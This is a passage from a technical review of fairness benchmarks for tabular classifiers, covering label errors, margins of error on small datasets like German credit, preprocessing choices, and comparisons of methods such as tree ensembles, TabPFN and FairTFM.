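Label errors did the most damage when a model could infer group membership from other features. If 20% of a group's positive outcomes are wrongly recorded as negative, a member with a 60% chance of a positive outcome appears to have only a 48% chance and falls below the usual 50% threshold. A model that can infer membership lowers its predictions for that group alone. Otherwise it lowers them for everyone, which reduces accuracy but creates a smaller gap between groups.

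Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the group usually had little effect, while Sharma and colleagues found instability. The results may differ because Ceccon and colleagues removed records regardless of their label, which kept the group's base rate the same until the group was gone, while most of Sharma and colleagues' settings changed the base rate.

Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence is weak. Excluding the group reduced the gap by 0.09 on German credit and 0.11 on Communities and Crime, but the standard deviation was 0.17 in both cases. Only the reduction for marital status on Adult, 0.13, was clearly larger than its standard deviation, 0.06. The German credit test sets each had 100 borrowers, of whom about 11 were young with good credit, so changing the prediction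 for one of those 11 moves the gap by about 0.09.

Neither study can show how a model would perform on the true outcomes, because the test labels keep whatever errors the datasets already had. The supposedly unbiased COMPAS test set, for instance, still records arrests.

### Datasets with two labels

A dataset with both a biased label and a more reliable one allows a more direct test. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one with 856 records of school pupils. The biased label records people's guesses about how the pupils would do at school, and the more reliable label records how they actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, with and without fairness methods, tested them against both labels, and averaged the results over five random splits.

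Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so the usual kind of benchmark would have ranked them misleadingly. The lending example shows the same pattern, but here the data are real and the label errors were not designed to fit a theorem.

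The dataset is small, however, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias too. Errors in guesses about pupils may also differ from errors in arrest records. On the ACS tasks, which Defrance and colleagues consider free of label bias, stricter fairness limits generally reduced performance. A fairness constraint should therefore not be expected to improve accuracy unless there is reason to think the labels are wrong.

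## How sample size, preprocessing and choice of data change the results

A fairness gap measured on a few hundred records has a large margin of error. Rezaei and colleagues used target samples of 400 German credit records. Under the conventional coding of sex, a random sample of that size contains about 80 good credits in the "female" group and 200 in the "male" group. If a classifier approves 80% of good credits in both groups, the standard error of the equal opportunity gap is

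$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{80}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx0.053.$$

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 percentage points either way. If the approval rate in the sample is 5 points higher for one group, the real difference could be 15 points in that group's favour or 5 points in the other's. The same calculation gives these margins for other samples:

| Sample | People or places compared | Assumed rate | 95% margin |
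|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 400 records | 80 "female" and 200 "male" good credits | 80% | ±10 points |
| German credit, 400 records | 44 "female" and 76 "male" bad credits | 50% | ±19 points |
| German credit, 400 records | 44 younger and 236 older good credits | 80% | ±13 points |
| German credit, all 1,000 records | 201 "female" and 499 "male" good credits | 80% | ±7 points |
| Communities and Crime, 30% test set, crime cut at the median | 221 and 77 high-crime communities | 80% | ±10 points |
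| Adult, 30% test set | 530 women and 2,990 men with high incomes | 80% | ±4 points |

Small samples also make fair models look unfair, because the gap is measured as an absolute value, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when averaged. In samples of 400 German credit records, a classifier with no real equal opportunity gap would show a gap of about 4 percentage points on average.

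Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, trained ordinary models on ten random splits of each dataset. The equalized odds gap between the sexes averaged 14.5 points on German credit, with a standard deviation of 11.6, and 14.2 points on Adult, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Chance alone could explain the German figure. In a test set of 200 records, a classifier with similar error rates and no real gap would show an average gap of 12 points if the gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, and 16 if it is their sum. Han and colleagues recommend against using German credit to assess fairness methods.

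Comparing two methods on the same records is more precise, because they make the same decision about most people. If the two disagree about 10% of the good credits in each group, the difference between their gaps has a margin of error of about 8 points in a sample of 400. Improvements from fairness methods are often smaller than that, and many in the benchmarks described below are 1 point or less. Larger improvements can also be uncertain. Ceccon and colleagues found a 9-point reduction on German credit, with a standard deviation of 17. Measuring a single gap to within 1 point would take about 43,000 records with the same mix of groups and labels.

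Researchers usually repeat the experiment on new random splits and average the results. This reduces the influence of any one split and shows how much the result depends on it, as in Ehyaei and colleagues' 10,000 samples per dataset. But all splits of German credit reuse the same 1,000 people, and two random samples of 400 share 160 records on average. Ten independent samples would reduce the margin of error from 10 points to about 3, but ten samples from the same table cannot reduce it below 7, the margin for the whole table, because their average only approaches the gap among those 1,000 borrowers. Resampling also cannot correct the sex column or show how the bank treated later applicants.

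### Models that disagree about the same person

These margins treat the classifier as fixed, but its decisions also change if a researcher trains it again on slightly different records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 training sets with replacement from the same training records and trained a model on each. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict a positive label for a person and $B_0$ a negative one, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

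$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Cooper and colleagues call this self-consistency. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly divided. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the models were almost evenly divided, so the prediction depended on the random choice of training sample.

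They also found that error rates by group differed greatly between individual models, but that the differences mostly averaged out. On German credit, random forests' false positive rates differed between the sexes by 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0. They concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that papers comparing only a few models may be reporting chance differences.

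The warning about chance is sound, but the claim that most benchmarks are close to fair is doubtful. In the paper's tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the overall error rate. They must therefore be shares of the whole group, instead of shares of the people with a negative or positive label. This can hide large gaps, as it does for logistic regression on 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017. The other published rates are enough to work out how many people in each group have a negative label:

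| | Non-white | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 11.3% | 11.5% | 0.2 points |
| People with a negative label | 29.6% | 21.3% | |
| False positives as a share of people with a negative label | 38% | 54% | 16 points |

The last row gives the false positive rate as most fairness papers define it. With this many records, sampling error cannot explain a gap of 16 points.

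To reduce arbitrary predictions, Cooper and colleagues combine the models' predictions by vote and withhold the result if self-consistency is below 0.75. On Adult, this lowered the error rate of random forests from 17% to 8% among people who still received a prediction. The error rate was close to 40% among the others, whom someone would have to assess in another way. On German credit, the gap in false positives between women and men fell to 0.3 points. But 99.9% of the women and 98.0% of the men who received a prediction got a positive one, which left little room for a gap.

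### Undocumented choices in preparing the data

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) criticizes fairness studies for often omitting minority groups and for not documenting preprocessing choices that affect the results. These practices can hide harm to small groups and make a study hard to reproduce. The paper also notes that some protected attributes are unavailable.

Merging groups can also hide a gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants, 50% of Black applicants and 70% of Asian applicants. If there are equally many Black and Asian applicants, a researcher who combines them into one "non-white" group will find an approval rate of 60% and no gap. A researcher who leaves out the Asian applicants will find a gap of 10 points between white and Black applicants, while one who compares all three groups separately will find a largest gap of 20 points, between Black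 and Asian applicants.

Studies that use the same dataset can give their models very different data. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, used 7,214 COMPAS records with six features, while Han and colleagues used 6,172 records with 405 features. Han and colleagues also compared accuracies from five earlier papers and found differences of up to 17 points on Adult and 9 points on German credit. They attribute these differences to preprocessing and data splits, although the five papers also tested different methods, some of which reduce accuracy to improve fairness.

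### Rankings across 44 datasets

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them in a standard way. They started from earlier surveys, including those by Fabris and colleagues and by Le Quy and colleagues, and added more datasets. They left out 11 others for reasons such as doubtful origin or restricted access. The 44 included datasets range from 118 records to 3.2 million, and nearly 60% come from the United States.

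The software makes the preparation choices explicit. Users decide which columns to keep, how to handle missing values, which label is positive, whether to combine sensitive attributes, whether to merge their values into a majority and a minority, and how to encode categories. The main options alone allow up to 96 versions of one dataset. Simson and colleagues offer their defaults as a documented starting point and do not claim that they are always right.

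They also provide smaller collections for researchers who cannot test on all 44 datasets. For two of these collections, an algorithm chose datasets on which fairness methods perform differently. Other collections cover a wider range of countries or contain only datasets with permissive licences.

Simson and colleagues combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. A dataset with three sensitive attributes, for example, gives one scenario for each attribute and one for each pair, six in total. They trained seven fairness methods and ordinary logistic regression on five random splits per scenario, which produced 5,440 models. The source and target came from the same distribution.

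No method was consistently best. Learning fair representations (which re-encodes the records before training), grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Grid search was also very unstable when Sharma and colleagues biased the training data, so a good average rank does not mean that a method will work well under a shift.

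Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict each method's performance from the dataset's characteristics. How well the other features predict the sensitive attribute was important for the equalized odds gap. Ceccon and colleagues found that this characteristic also affected the damage from label errors. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

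Part of the change in rankings must be due to chance. Many methods changed a score by 0.01 or less, which is far below the margin of error on the smaller datasets. Even seven equally good methods would rank in a different order on each dataset. The 136 scenarios also come from only 44 datasets, so they are not independent tests. A dataset with six scenarios counts six times.

### Tree ensembles as a baseline

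Many papers compare a new fairness method only with other neural networks, although ensembles of decision trees often predict better on tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including German credit and Communities and Crime, and tried more than 340,000 settings. They used two sensitive attributes to divide each dataset into four groups. Their main measure was accuracy in the model's worst group, which shows how the model would perform if the target data contained only that group.

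Tree ensembles such as XGBoost and random forests matched or outperformed both the fairness methods and the methods designed for worst-case distributions. Only two competitors had higher worst-group accuracy, one on Adult and one on Communities and Crime, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also needed much less computing time. On the largest dataset, running 12,000 XGBoost settings took one day on a CPU, while running 3,250 settings of a worst-case method took 58 days on a GPU.

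Equal accuracy does not imply equalized odds. A lender could be right about 80% of applicants in each group while wrongly refusing people in one and wrongly approving people in the other. Comparing the best result from each method favours methods with more settings, because the highest of 12,000 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 3,250. This matters most on small datasets such as German credit.

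Gardner (2024), in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, combined this study with TableShift and concluded that standard models with low error on the source data were among the most robust under both kinds of shift. Consistent with this, fairness methods in WhyShift showed no clear improvement over XGBoost. All three studies mainly measured accuracy, so they support using a tree ensemble as a baseline but do not show that it keeps fairness gaps small.

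### TabPFN under different sample sizes and shifts

TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given labelled records as examples, it predicts the labels of new ones without further training. Liu, Khalil and Goel compared TabPFN with logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (January 2026), using Adult, Law School, a bank dataset and records of 303 heart patients.

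With 500 training records from Adult, TabPFN had a smaller demographic parity gap than the conventional models. Its equalized odds gap grew moderately with larger training sets. However, TabPFN never received more than 5,000 example records, so for the version without further training, any increase in the gap at larger sizes probably reflects which records the researchers drew.

To create a shift, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the people in certain groups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in Adult and minority students with high admission test scores in Law School. They compared each biased sample with an unbiased one of the same size. The table shows equalized odds gaps averaged over two sensitive attributes and five runs.

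| Dataset | TabPFN, unbiased | TabPFN, biased | Random forest, unbiased | Random forest, biased | Logistic regression, unbiased | Logistic regression, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Bank | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Law School | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Adult | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

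The biased sample widened every gap on Adult and narrowed every gap on Bank and Law School, so the dataset mattered more than the model. Liu and colleagues write that TabPFN had the lowest equalized odds gap on Law School, but random forests and logistic regression both had smaller ones. They call the biased sampling a covariate shift, but they also say that selection depended partly on the outcome, in which case the probability of a label given the features changes too.

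Another test added an artificial column that predicted the label in the training data, then reversed the relation in the test data. TabPFN was still 87% accurate on Heart, where logistic regression fell to 49%. On Law School, TabPFN was only 21% accurate, compared with 56% for random forests, but its demographic parity gap was just 0.04.

### A foundation model trained for fairness

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into this kind of advance training. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables, each with a randomly chosen column as the sensitive attribute. The training used a form of adversarial debiasing, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the fairness penalty.

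The FairTFM evaluation used 120 census tasks, which combine the five ACS problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. Another 12 tasks came from Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Law School, a hospital dataset and descriptions of celebrity photographs. The equalized odds gaps below are maximums, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, census | Gap, census | Accuracy, other tasks | Gap, other tasks |
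|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 0.145 | 79.3% | 0.106 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.144 | 78.0% | 0.099 |
| XGBoost with exponentiated gradient | | | 77.8% | 0.083 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.078 | 73.7% | 0.062 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda=0.7$ | 72.9% | 0.098 | 75.2% | 0.056 |
| FairTFM, $\lambda=25$ | 68.8% | 0.072 | 70.8% | 0.015 |

TabPFN 2.5 was more accurate than XGBoost but no fairer on average. FairTFM had smaller gaps than either but was less accurate. FairPFN, an earlier model trained for a causal definition of fairness, also had small gaps. Exponentiated gradient kept almost all of XGBoost's accuracy but reduced the gap much less. Even at 0.01, the strictest tolerance tried for the equalized odds constraint, its average gap on test records was 0.084.

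FairTFM's main practical advantage is that it needs no new training for each task. In a closer comparison on Alabama income data, exponentiated gradient offered better trade-offs for equal opportunity and equalized odds when the sensitive attribute was age. XGBoost used default settings throughout, so the comparison may understate how well a tuned tree ensemble can perform.

The smallest gap in the table, from FairTFM with $\lambda=25$, is suspect because the model may have made nearly the same decision about everyone on some tasks. Its accuracy across all 12 other tasks was only 70.8%. Eight of those tasks use Adult, COMPAS, German credit or Law School, where predicting the more common label for everyone would be right about 75% of the time on average. FairTFM still ranked people fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74.

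Kenfack and colleagues split all the data at random, so the experiment does not test fairness under shift. They also restricted the census race groups to white and Black people. The two German credit tasks had only 200 test records each, so the equal opportunity gap between the sexes has a margin of error of about 15 points. An average over many tasks is more reliable than either German credit result, but a lender cannot use it to predict how the model would behave on data like its own.

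### Fairness practices on altered datasets

Monjezi and colleagues tested whether common fairness advice still works when a dataset changes slightly. They estimated a causal graph for each of six datasets. Often the data don't determine the direction of a causal link, such as whether sex influences occupation in Adult or the reverse, so several graphs fit equally well. The researchers generated artificial datasets from these graphs, then searched for two similar datasets on which the same practice had opposite effects.

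Two methods that adjust a trained model's predictions were tested on five datasets with three kinds of model. The method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate threshold for each group, was robust in five of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. The other method, calibrated equalized odds, was robust in two. With logistic regression on Adult, separate thresholds widened the equal opportunity gap by 27 points on one artificial dataset and narrowed it by 10 on another.

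In another experiment, Monjezi and colleagues changed the share of positive labels and looked at the choice of features. The table shows how much the equal opportunity gap changed, in percentage points, on the two datasets their search found. A positive number means the practice widened the gap.

| Practice, with logistic regression | Adult | COMPAS | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the sensitive attribute | −26 and +24 | −2 and +9 | −2 and +16 |
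| Keeping features that pass a statistical test | −1 and +2 | −1 and +8 | −1 and +12 |
| Keeping the top 10% of features | −33 and +40 | −4 and +6 | +1 and +26 |

The last practice is extreme on these datasets, because 10% of Adult's ten features is one feature. The researchers made the change by raising the probability of a positive label for given features. They call this a label shift, but it is a concept shift where the features cause the label.

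These figures show how badly a practice can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails. The search was designed to find contradictory results among many artificial datasets, and Heart has only 297 patients. On the original datasets, the feature choices changed the gap by at most 9 points.

Another problem is that the paper's formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of by the people with a positive label. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of high earners in both groups, and 30% of one group and 10% of the other are high earners. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the printed formula gives a gap of 16 points. If the experiments used this formula, some of the changes in the gap under a shift in labels are changes in base rates.

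### Reporting results on small benchmarks

Readers could avoid such doubts if papers published the number of records and positive predictions in every group-label cell. An invented result for a German credit target sample needs only eight counts:

| Group and label | Records | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Female", good credit | 80 | 61 |
| "Female", bad credit | 44 | 20 |
| "Male", good credit | 200 | 162 |
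| "Male", bad credit | 76 | 38 |

These counts let readers calculate a demographic parity gap of 7.1 points and an equal opportunity gap of 4.8. The equalized odds gap is 4.8 points if it is defined as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and 9.3 if it is defined as their sum. The margins of error are about 10 points for demographic parity, 11 for the true positive rates and 19 for the false positive rates, so the sample does not show a difference between the groups. The same eight counts for the source data would show whether a gap grew after the shift or was already there.

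A paper that compares two methods should also report an interval for the difference between their gaps on the same records. If it averages over repeated splits, it should report the standard deviation across splits without treating them as independent samples. It should also report how many runs failed for each method. Shifty's averages, for example, exclude the runs that returned no model.

Making more comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. A paper that compares a new method with six others on three fairness gaps at three strengths of shift makes 54 comparisons. Even if all the methods were equally fair, we would expect two or three comparisons to look significant at the 5% level.

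A paper should state which version of the dataset it used, what thresholds defined the label and the groups, and which records it left out. Published preprocessing code would answer most of these questions. Researchers should choose every setting on source data, unless the method explicitly requires target labels, and report how many settings they tried. Comparing the method with a tuned tree ensemble and with a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone would help readers judge the result. A method reported to have small gaps between groups should at least be more accurate than that rule, or have a lower weighted error where some mistakes are more serious than others.
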